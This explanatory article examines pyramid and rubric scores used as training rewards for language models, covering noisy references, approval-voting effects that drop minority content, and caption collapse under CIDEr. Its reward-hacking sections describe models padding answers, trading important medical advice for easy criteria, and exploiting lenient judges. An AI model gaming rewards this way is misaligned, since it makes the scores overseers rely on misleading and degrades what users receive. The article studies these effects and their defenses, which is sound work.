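Some of this growth comes from splitting existing units. When a summary states only part of a unit, the annotator has to split it in two, and Teufel and van Halteren estimate that this contributes about as much to the growth as new content does. Of the 256 units, 87 weren't in the BBC report. Some came from the writers' own knowledge, and others were mistakes, such as the claim that police arrested the suspect at the scene. The rare units therefore include both overlooked facts and errors, and more references will add more of each.

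### What small samples do to a minority

Adding references can change weights a lot, even for content that most people include. One summary of the Philippine Airlines articles scored 0.76 against the three other original references but 0.52 against nine. It lacked four facts, including the airline's talks with Cathay Pacific and their collapse, that had fairly low weights with three references but high weights with nine. Such a shift may not be unusual. If two-thirds of all writers would include a fact, at most one of three randomly chosen references will include it about 26% of the time.

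Minority views are easier to miss. Suppose 20% of potential writers think a certain fact belongs in the answer, and each of them would include it. If the references come from n randomly chosen writers, the chance that none of them includes the fact is:

P(absent) = (1 − 0.20)ⁿ

This gives 0.33 for five references, 0.11 for ten and 0.01 for twenty. A 95% chance of seeing the fact at least once takes fourteen references. If tight word limits mean that only half of the people who hold the view include the fact, five references will miss it 59% of the time.

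Seeing the fact once still doesn't show what share of writers would include it. In a set of five references, a fact that 20% of writers would include has a 41% chance of getting a weight of exactly 1. The chance is 26% for a fact that 40% would include and 20% for one that only 5% would include. The standard error of an estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for p = 0.20 is 18 percentage points with five references. Reducing it to 5 points would take 64 references.

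Small samples can also turn a minority into a majority. Suppose writers belong to two blocs, one with 60% of them and the other with 40%, and each bloc has its own view of what matters. Five random references give the smaller bloc at least three places with probability:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.32

So the content that the smaller bloc favors would get the higher weights in nearly a third of cases. With 21 references, this still happens 17% of the time.

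Whether real writers form such blocs depends on the task. Van Halteren and Teufel looked for them in the Fortuyn summaries by measuring how many units each pair of writers shared. They found only a few small clusters, though they didn't rule out others. But those writers were all writing a general summary of a single news report. People reading about Mark's house as burglars or as homebuyers would probably divide much more clearly.

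These errors have little effect on a ranking of systems. As Nenkova and Passonneau point out, the heavily weighted units dominate the score, so it can stabilize while the weights of rare units are still mostly noise. Averaging over dozens of topics then removes much of the remaining error.

A reward applies to one answer to one prompt. Training averages over prompts in a sense, because a model learns to mention side effects in medical answers from many sets of references, so chance omissions in some of them matter less. But the reward for mentioning a fact specific to one prompt depends entirely on that prompt's references. If all five writers happen to leave the fact out, mentioning it earns no reward, no matter how often the model trains on that prompt.

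## How can a weighted list of content become a training reward?

A pyramid's weights can serve as a reward once software can check which content units an answer contains. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Several people write references for each training prompt, and an annotator or a language model builds a pyramid from them.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A second language model, the *judge*, decides which units each answer contains.
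4. A program adds up the weights of those units and passes the sum, usually divided by some maximum, to the training algorithm.

Most of the experiments below use the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward for all answers in the group sampled from the same prompt, then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable.

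GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a unit with a low weight can still have a large effect on training. Suppose four answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85, and the last is higher only because it includes a unit that a single reference mentions. After the division, the first three answers get −0.58 each and the last gets 1.73, exactly as if the rewards had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the answers tie on everything else, the model moves toward the one that includes the rare unit. A unit that all the answers include, or that none of them includes, has no effect.

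### The same formula as a rubric

Developers already train models on weighted lists, though not on pyramids. A *rubric* is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for grading a response, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned one into a reward as follows:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. If each criterion has the form "the answer says that the roof leaks", and each weight is a count of references, r is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the pyramid's total weight, which is how Zhang and Bansal score summaries. The modified pyramid score has the same numerator and a smaller denominator. Each of these denominators is the same for every answer to a prompt, so GRPO's rescaling cancels it, and the two rewards produce identical updates. The original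 pyramid score's denominator depends on how many units the answer contains, so rescaling does not cancel it.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, usually from a single reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric assigns 5 points each to the formula and the cautious dose, 4 to the reason for caution, and 2 to interpreting one of the blood values. To train with the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues replaced such points with fixed weights for four labels: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

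Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared the results with training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This best version gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of using the weighted sum. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

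A smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and using both added 12. So much of the benefit comes from having any reference at all, which is encouraging for a method that starts with several.

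The evidence that weights help is weaker. In another comparison, rubrics with importance labels led to a score of 37.2%, and the same rubrics without labels led to 38.8%. A difference this small may be noise, but it doesn't suggest that the labels helped. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. If this carries over to pyramids, including the less common units may matter more than their exact weights.

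### Where the weights come from

In many benchmarks, the people who write the criteria also set the weights. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a test of research assistants in which AI researchers weighted 931 criteria from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

Expert weights can be badly off. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked them against a panel of five simulated experts, which GPT-5.5 generated for each task. For an audit of emergency cardiac care, the panel included a paramedic and a cardiologist. Each expert marked every criterion as essential or not, and the votes gave a ratio:

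CVR = (nₑ − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

N is the number of experts on the panel, and nₑ is the number who voted "essential". With five experts, a criterion gets a ratio of 1 if all of them call it essential, 0.2 if three do, and −1 if none does. In 10 of 48 human-written rubrics, the criteria with more weight tended to have lower ratios, so a response could fail the criteria that the panel considered most important and still score well.

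The ratio is a rescaled vote count, like the nugget votes that Lin and Demner-Fushman collected from people. But all five votes here come from one model, so the panel could make mistakes that the human experts did not. Aich and colleagues used the ratio to audit rubrics, not to train a model.

Gunjal and colleagues asked a language model for weights directly, in the form of labels, which takes little compute. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, argue that models are unreliable when weighting a whole list at once. They ask a model which of two criteria is more important, for every pair and in both orders, and count a preference only if it is the same in both orders. The method treats each preference as meaning that one criterion should weigh a fixed multiple of the other. If that multiple is 2 and the model ranks A above B, B above C, and A above C, the method assigns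 weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. When the judgments contradict one another too much, the method has the model revise them.

Yang and colleagues report that this predicts human preferences between answers better than equal weights do and trains better models. In one of their illustrations, a response that names the wrong capital of France wins under equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Gunjal and colleagues, since weights matter most when a list mixes substance with trivia. Trivia should be less of a problem in a pyramid, which contains only things that someone chose to include. However, the comparisons reflect one model's opinion of what matters, and the models Trienes and colleagues tested often disagreed with experts about that.

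Weights can also come from people's preferences. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. Their reward has nine parts, including the share of sentences that offer criticism, the share that offer suggestions, and the word overlap between the review and the paper. To set the weights, they took votes on pairs of reviews and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score that predicts its chance of winning. Out of a total weight of 9, word overlap received 8.67, suggestions 0.16, and comments on importance and relevance 0.11. The other six parts, including criticism, received 0.01 each.

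Word overlap has a narrower range than the other measures, so it needs a larger weight to have the same effect, but that explains a weight about 8 times larger, not 50 times. Taechoyotin and Acuna found that a model trained with equal weights gave more substantive feedback. People may well have preferred reviews that discussed the paper in detail, and word overlap tracked this best. Once word overlap is rewarded, though, a model can raise it by repeating the paper's vocabulary.

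None of these projects weights a point by the number of people who included it in their own answers. Gunjal and colleagues usually had one reference per prompt, so every count would have been 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has several models propose criteria independently and then merges the lists. Counting how many models proposed each criterion would be a small further step, but it would measure agreement among models rather than people. The evidence for using reference counts to reward long answers is therefore indirect.

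### CIDEr, a consensus reward for captions

The nearest precedent comes from image captioning. Each photograph in MS COCO, a standard dataset, has about five captions by different people. *CIDEr* (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation) compares the words and short phrases in a new caption with those in each human caption and averages the results. A phrase counts for more when more people used it, much as a unit does in a pyramid. CIDEr also gives extra weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) interprets this as a preference for detailed captions over generic ones like "a boy is playing a game".

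From about 2017, researchers commonly used CIDEr as the reward for training caption models. The models' scores improved, but their captions became generic. Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto (2022), in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning*, examined three such models. The dataset's vocabulary had 9,487 words, but the models' captions used only 445, 577 and 753 different ones. The best of the three wrote the same caption for four different pictures. It never used words like "tied" and "docked", and it left out details that required them.

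This is odd for a score that favors rare phrases. Honda and colleagues attribute it to the training procedure. Such an algorithm can reward only what the model writes, and caption models already favor common words when this stage begins. Rare words seldom appear in the samples, so they are seldom rewarded, and common words displace them further.

The choice of reward also affects vocabulary. *Describing like humans* (2019) found that training on CIDEr shrank the vocabulary drastically. It stayed larger than with CIDEr when the reward depended on whether a program could identify the right image from the caption. *Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (2018) attributes the problem to the standard metrics, which favor common phrases and therefore captions that fit many similar pictures.

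Researchers then tried to reward variety directly. *Towards Diverse and Accurate Image Captions via Reinforcing Determinantal Point Process* (2019), for example, scores a whole set of captions for both quality and diversity. Honda and colleagues instead took finished models and briefly retrained their last layer on human captions, with extra emphasis on words that the models considered unlikely. The last column below shows how often a program could pick out the right image from the caption on its first try:

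| Model | Different words used | CIDEr | Right image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att2in | 445 → 1,102 | 117.4 → 109.3 | 16.3% → 21.1% |
| UpDown | 577 → 1,275 | 122.7 → 110.0 | 21.1% → 26.7% |
| Transformer | 753 → 1,964 | 127.7 → 107.3 | 26.6% → 33.5% |

The captions became more specific, and the CIDEr consensus score fell every time. Another metric, which agrees better with human ratings, rose slightly for all three models, so the lower CIDEr scores don't seem to reflect worse captions.

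Captions average about nine words, and a long answer has much more room for detail, so a pyramid reward may narrow content less. But the sampling problem would remain, because a weight of 1 or 4 for the leaking roof makes no difference if the model never mentions it in the answers it writes during training.

### How to game a pyramid score

A model in training will learn any easy way to raise its score, and both pyramid scores allow one. For example, the earlier pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four units of weight 3. The weights sum to 20, so the four references average five units each, and the highest total weight for five units is 17.

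| Text | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of weight 4, and nothing else | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/17 = 0.24 |
| One unit of weight 4 and one of weight 3 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 7/17 = 0.41 |
| All six units | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/17 = 1.18 |
| All six units plus thirty that no reference contains | 20/20 = 1.00 | 20/17 = 1.18 |

Under the original score, a text that states one fact all four writers included loses points if it adds a fact that only three included. Training on this score therefore encourages a model to say very little.

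The modified score rewards including more content, since every additional unit raises it. The original score doesn't reliably penalize padding either, because its maximum stops growing once the ideal text has included every unit in the pyramid.

Listing everything earns the largest reward when the reference writers disagree most. If four references have six units each and share none of them, the maximum for an average-length text is 6, so a text that states all 24 units scores 24/6 = 4. If the references are identical, listing everything scores 1. Nenkova and colleagues never saw scores above 1 in practice, but the summarizers they evaluated weren't being trained to maximize the score.

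Capping the score at 1, as the standard formula in *Autorubric* does, only partly removes the incentive to list everything. In the example, a text with the five best units would score 1, and adding the sixth unit or a page of padding would neither raise nor lower the score. GRPO also couldn't distinguish between answers that had reached the cap. The incentive to list everything remains until an answer has covered as much as an ideal reference, which few answers will do when the references differ.

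Length needs its own rule, like the word limit in the DUC evaluations. Yu and colleagues give zero reward to any response over a maximum length. A gradual penalty can also work. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, using several judges. With one judge, the share of answers longer than 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% after. With another, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

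### Easy facts in place of important ones

Limiting length doesn't ensure that a model chooses the right content. In a weighted sum, a few easy points can make up for missing a hard one, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this effect in medical advice. The study trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on a weighted sum of medical criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

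Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical advice. The damage depends on the task, since the same judges almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing.

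Before training began, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Meeting a criterion adds the same reward whether it takes clinical reasoning or a stock phrase about drinking enough water, so the model has an incentive to use stock phrases.

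Shortening the answers by 42% did not change appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. Suppose three criteria have weight 1 each. In a plain sum, meeting one more of them always adds 1. In a group, it adds 3 if the answer already meets the other two and nothing otherwise, so an isolated fact earns no reward.

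The full version of this method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because credit in one group can still make up for credit lost in another.

Grouping would also help a pyramid handle units that depend on each other. In the earlier example of a drug that worked only in men, an answer would get no credit for reporting the success without the restriction. But someone has to decide which units belong together, and the reference counts don't contain that information.

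Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule for questions about images. An answer gets zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Under a similar rule in the nugget evaluations, the median answer scored zero on most questions. In GRPO, a group of answers that all score zero has no effect on the model, so a strict rule works only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

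### When the judge is wrong

This assumes that the judge correctly detects which units an answer contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 10.3% of its medical judgments and 19.8% of its science judgments. For GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%.

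Errors like these partly cancel out in an evaluation, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and measured the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, even though its reward kept rising.

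Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 of these errors into three groups. In 36%, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. Content units are short, which should prevent many errors of the first kind, but they are also loosely defined, which may make the other two kinds more likely. Human annotators could treat "accused" and "indicted" as equivalent without much harm, but a model in training may learn how loose a match the judge will accept.

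Even after training with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while models that graded without it preferred the original model's. The trained model improved mostly in completeness and got worse in factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. A pyramid is vulnerable to the same shift, because a false statement that appears in no reference has weight 0 and doesn't lower the modified score.

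Researchers have proposed several partial defenses:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regularly has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers, to detect when the training judge has become too generous. The method itself, as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. With a pyramid, one could leave out a random reference. *RubricArmor* itself tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.
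- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge and study how quickly a model discovers them.
- Yu and colleagues use ordinary code to check anything with an exact answer, such as a time or a position in an image. A model first extracts the value from the response without seeing the correct one, so it can't simply copy it.

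### Averaging judges, and unequal influence

Judges also disagree with one another. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same research reports, they agreed on 78.5% of the criteria (Cohen's kappa of 0.53). Liu and colleagues found that such differences carry over into training. Models trained with identical rubrics but five different judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores (0.043) was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge (0.039).

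Training on the average of two judges' scores worked less well than training on the better judge alone. The model trained on the average scored 0.307, while the models trained on each judge separately scored 0.296 and 0.338. Liu and colleagues then ignored the answers on which the judges disagreed most, replacing the reward for each one with the group's average so that it had no effect on the update. Excluding about 5% of answers raised the score to 0.347. The score reached 0.364 with a different pair of judges and more weight for whichever was more confident.

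However, the method is sensitive to its settings. Of the four disagreement thresholds tested, one raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but the other three lowered it, in one case to 0.251. Liu and colleagues also warn that the excluded answers may include some where one judge correctly noticed a danger the other missed.

In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a single judge and reduce the influence of its doubtful judgments. They ask the judge about each criterion in six different wordings and give the criterion less weight when the answers vary. They report better agreement with human preferences and better results in training. But this makes the weight depend partly on how easy a fact is to check. In a pyramid, a subtle point that every writer included could end up with less weight than a plain one that only half of them included.

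A criterion's influence can differ from its assigned weight even when nobody adjusts the weights. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *gain* as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average score for answers that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times its gain. For a yes-or-no judge, the gain is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose a judge credits a vaguely worded unit in 70% of the answers that contain it and in 30% of those that don't. The gain is 0.4, so if the unit has a weight of 4, its effective weight is 1.6. A clearly worded unit with a weight of 2 and rates of 98% and 2% counts for more, because its effective weight is 1.92.

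In one of their datasets, where the judge gave graded scores, the reward ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains favored the better answer and 86% when they favored the worse one. Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the natural correction, reduced the share of groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75% to 70%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Rescaling made little difference when the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts. Fan and colleagues get better results by limiting how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers.

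Finally, a model trained on a list of facts needs a test that doesn't use the same kind of list. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes reports by first guessing which nuggets an evaluator will look for. For a report on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, it correctly guessed that the human-written list would include how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. When they gave the system the actual nuggets, or let it filter its sentences with the evaluator's own instructions, it could reach nearly perfect scores. Scores can be inflated this way without anyone cheating, because a model that proposes nuggets for training may propose much the same ones for testing. References by new writers, along with a check that uses no list, would make it easier to tell whether the answers have really improved.

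## What happens to content that only a minority of references include?

Suppose ten people summarize a drug trial in four facts each. All ten include the main result, S, that the drug worked. Six have a health service's budget in mind and add the same three facts about cost, C1 to C3. The other four have patients in mind and add the same three facts about side effects, H1 to H3. The pyramid then has one unit of weight 10, three of weight 6 and three of weight 4.

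Every reference has four units, so the original and modified scores of a four-fact text are the same:

| Text | Sum of weights | Pyramid score |
|---|---|---|
| S, C1, C2, C3 | 10 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 28 | 28/28 = 1.00 |
| S, C1, C2, H1 | 10 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 26 | 26/28 = 0.93 |
| S, C1, H1, H2 | 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24 | 24/28 = 0.86 |
| S, H1, H2, H3 | 10 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 22 | 22/28 = 0.79 |

These scores are lenient as grades. Replacing one cost fact with a side effect lowers the score by 0.07, barely more than the 0.06 difference that Nenkova and colleagues treat as negligible. Even a text with no cost facts scores 0.79.

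The same scores are much harsher when used as a training target. A text that contains S and h side effects scores 1 − h/14. Replacing a side effect with a cost fact raises the score by 1/14 whatever else the text contains, so a model that fully maximizes the score will never mention a side effect, although four of the ten writers gave side effects three-quarters of their space.

GRPO also removes the leniency when it rescales rewards. Late in training, a group of eight answers might contain seven copies of the highest-scoring text and one text that mentions a single side effect. The latter gets a rescaled reward of −2.65, so GRPO penalizes such texts most strongly once they have become rare.

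The majority doesn't have to be large. With 51 cost writers and 49 side-effect writers, the highest-scoring text still includes no side effects, although the text with three scores 247/253, or 0.98.

### Why this is approval voting

In approval voting for k seats, each voter names the candidates they find acceptable, and the k candidates named most often win. Pyramid scoring follows the same rule if each reference writer is a voter, each content unit is a candidate, and including a unit counts as approving of it.

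To prove this, let R₁ to Rₙ be the sets of units in the n references, and let T be the set of units in a text. Weights are counts of references, so the text's total weight is:

Σ over u in T of (number of references containing u) = Σ over i from 1 to n of |T ∩ Rᵢ|

Here |T ∩ Rᵢ| is the number of units that the text shares with reference i. Both sides count the same pairs of a text unit and a reference that contains it, the left side by unit and the right side by reference.

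*Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) defines the winners of a k-seat approval election as the k candidates that maximize the sum on the right. The denominator of the pyramid score is the same for all texts with k units, so the units of the highest-scoring text form the winning committee.

Counting reference by reference makes it clear who gains and who loses:

| Text | Facts shared with each of the 6 cost writers | Facts shared with each of the 4 side-effect writers | Total |
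|---|---|---|---|
| S, C1, C2, C3 | 4 | 1 | 24 + 4 = 28 |
| S, C1, C2, H1 | 3 | 2 | 18 + 8 = 26 |
| S, C1, H1, H2 | 2 | 3 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| S, H1, H2, H3 | 1 | 4 | 6 + 16 = 22 |

The top text covers everything that six of the writers included, but only the main result from the other four. The second text covers at least half of what each writer included.

Political scientists and economists know this weakness well. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) describes an election for k seats in which 51% of voters approve one set of k candidates and the rest approve a completely different set. The candidates approved by the 51% win every seat. The paper proposes a minimum standard called *justified representation*. If there are n voters and at least n/k of them approve of the same candidate, at least one voter in that group must approve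 of a winner. Approval voting can violate this standard.

The drug trial narrowly meets this standard, because the side-effect writers also approve of S, the main result, which wins a place. But if everyone takes S for granted and votes only on the other three places, the standard protects any group of at least 10/3 voters who agree on a candidate. The four side-effect writers are such a group, and none of their facts wins, so the outcome violates the standard.

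The top text contains 2.8 of the average writer's four facts, compared with 2.6 for the second text, so it does the most good in total if every fact is worth the same to every reader who wants it. That assumption may not hold. A reader who already has two facts about cost may gain little from a third, while someone deciding whether to take the drug may gain a lot from a first fact about side effects. Other voting rules can allow for this by giving less credit for each additional fact from the same writer.

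References also differ from ordinary ballots because a length limit forces writers to leave out things they consider important. The six writers who included cost may well think a summary should mention side effects too, and if they marked a list of nuggets instead, H1 might get ten votes. The proof holds whether the votes come from references or from marked lists.

### When minority content survives

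A text can include minority content if it is long enough. With room for seven facts, the highest-scoring text includes all seven, for a total weight of 40. But it includes side effects only when there is room left after all the cost facts.

In practice, most references may share too few facts to fill a summary. In van Halteren and Teufel's 50 summaries of the Fortuyn report, only 19 units appeared in at least half, so an ideal summary with 30 units would include 11 that most writers left out. The most minority content is lost when a majority agrees on enough facts to fill the whole text, as it does in the drug trial.

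Allowing a longer text also helps only if the reward increases when the text includes more facts. The original score doesn't increase, because S and the three cost facts already get the maximum score, and neither does a modified score capped at 1. A developer would have to leave the modified score uncapped and limit length separately, or compute the maximum for a seven-fact text.

Some overlap between the blocs can also be enough to get a minority's fact into the best text. Suppose two of the six cost writers think one side effect deserves a mention and replace C3 with H1. The weight of C3 falls to 4 and that of H1 rises to 6, so the best four-fact text becomes S, C1, C2 and H1.

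A majority's facts can rank below a minority's if the majority spreads its choices. If the six cost writers choose from six cost facts, and each fact appears in three references, each has weight 3. The side effects still have weight 4, so they take all three remaining places. The weights therefore depend on whether writers who share a concern choose the same facts, as well as on how many writers share it. They also depend on the annotator, who could split one widely shared concern too finely into several rare units.

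Finally, the effect is weaker when the optimization is weak. Suppose an untrained model always reports S and picks the other three facts at random from the six. About 95% of its texts mention at least one side effect. If a developer generates several texts and keeps the one with the highest pyramid score, the figure falls as the number of texts grows:

| Texts generated | Chance that the chosen text mentions a side effect |
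|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 16 | 44% |
| 64 | 4% |

Training can also include a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal trained model produces each text with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score/β). In this example, β = 0.1 leaves side effects in 87% of texts, while β = 0.01 leaves them in 0.7%. A strong enough penalty therefore preserves minority content, but only by limiting how much the model learns from the score.

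### Evidence from human summaries and public opinions

Human summaries provide a first hint that an unusual perspective lowers a summary's score. When Teufel and van Halteren scored summaries of the Kuwait article, a few human summaries scored very low, and the machine summaries as a group didn't score significantly worse than the human ones. They attributed the very low human scores to the summaries being especially short, having "a deviating angle on the story", or both.

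The drug trial would produce the same pattern. Scoring each writer's summary against the other nine gives the cost writers 1.00 and the side-effect writers 0.67, though nobody has made a mistake. But Teufel and van Halteren don't separate the effect of angle from the effect of length. Their score is a plain sum of weights without a maximum, so short summaries tend to score low whatever their angle.

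*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) tests the voting rule more directly, using data from public consultations on Remesh. People on this platform write short opinions and vote on some of the opinions that others wrote, and a statistical model fills in the missing votes. The task was to pick a few opinions that represent everyone, and one method picked those with the most approvals.

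Selecting the most-approved opinions did no better than picking opinions at random, and sometimes did worse, on two divisive questions about protests with 105 and 307 participants in the US. Hafid and colleagues counted how many people approved of none of the selected opinions. They also measured how far the most neglected opinion was from its closest match in the selection, based on who had voted for each. By the second measure, the most-approved opinions usually gave the worst coverage of all the methods. They tended to be close together because the same people approved of them.

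Two questions are a small sample, but the findings also held on data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, where no votes were missing. The problem was smaller on four less divisive questions, because most opinions there had wide support. A pyramid would avoid some of the clustering, since it merges statements that mean the same thing. Some would remain, because C1, C2 and C3 are different facts with exactly the same supporters.

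Representation can also be uneven when the summarizer doesn't count votes. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) describes a test in which an older algorithm, based on patterns of word use, picked ten statements as a summary. The selection was unbalanced according to labels that people had assigned to the statements.

### Evidence from language models

Language models neglect minority opinions to some extent even without a pyramid reward. The largest recent study is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which tested 18 models on opinions about ten public questions. For its analysis of minorities, it collected 1,000 new opinions each on US tariff policy and on how AI has changed people's lives. Each model summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question. A smaller model, which the researchers trained on 3,600 human assessments of summaries, then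 rated from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion.

They identified minority opinions in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes. Second, they used software to find the opinions whose meaning was most unusual among those with the same stance or topic. The table gives the difference in average representation between the other opinions and the minority ones:

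| How the study identified minority opinions | Tariffs | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own judgment | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Unusual meaning, according to software | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Randomly drawn groups of the same sizes differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps. A gap of 0.08 is also substantial on this scale, since the overall scores of the best and worst models, averaged over four aspects of quality, differed by only 0.07.

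Still, the two methods mostly found different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Many who considered themselves a minority expressed common views, often hesitantly. One wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs. A hesitant or vague opinion may get a low rating because it is hard to match to any summary, and the random groups don't control for this. The software, by contrast, flagged someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, which a summary of 1,000 opinions should probably leave out.

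The rating model is also imperfect. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with human judgments, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The study is good evidence of a consistent tendency, but the tendency's exact size is less certain.

Reviews allow a different test because researchers can control how many people are on each side. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) had models summarize sets of eight Amazon reviews or 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were split evenly between two sides, and the rest were split 75 to 25 in either direction. When simply asked for a summary, five models from 2023 and 2024 failed to reflect the proportions of the input in about 55% to 58% of cases. Telling the models to count the opinions on each side first didn't help on its own, and the failure rate rose for four of the five.

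These failures include summaries that gave the minority too much space, so the figures don't measure how often minorities get too little. Huang and colleagues also use a different standard from pyramid scoring. They would want a quarter of the summary to reflect a 25% minority, but the summary with the highest pyramid score may include nothing from that minority.

Film critics disagree often enough to make the problem practical. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, found directly opposing views on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting, for about 40% of the films in a Rotten Tomatoes dataset. They had five models merge the reviews of each film into a summary, and GPT-4.1 rated the results from 1 to 10:

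| Model | Covers the main and disputed opinions | Makes the disagreement explicit | Supported by the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.66 | 8.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.17 | 6.36 | 8.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.09 | 6.68 | 8.19 |
| LLaMA-8B | 3.84 | 3.25 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.45 | 1.18 | 2.16 |

Aghaebe and colleagues also read summaries of 50 films themselves. The LLaMA models often strongly favored the majority, while GPT-5 explicitly distinguished majority from minority views. LLaMA-3B's summaries had little support in the reviews and some were barely usable, so the lowest scores don't necessarily reflect a bias against minority views. But GPT-5 and the Qwen models show that a summarizer can report both sides when instructed to, and even a 4-billion-parameter model did this well.

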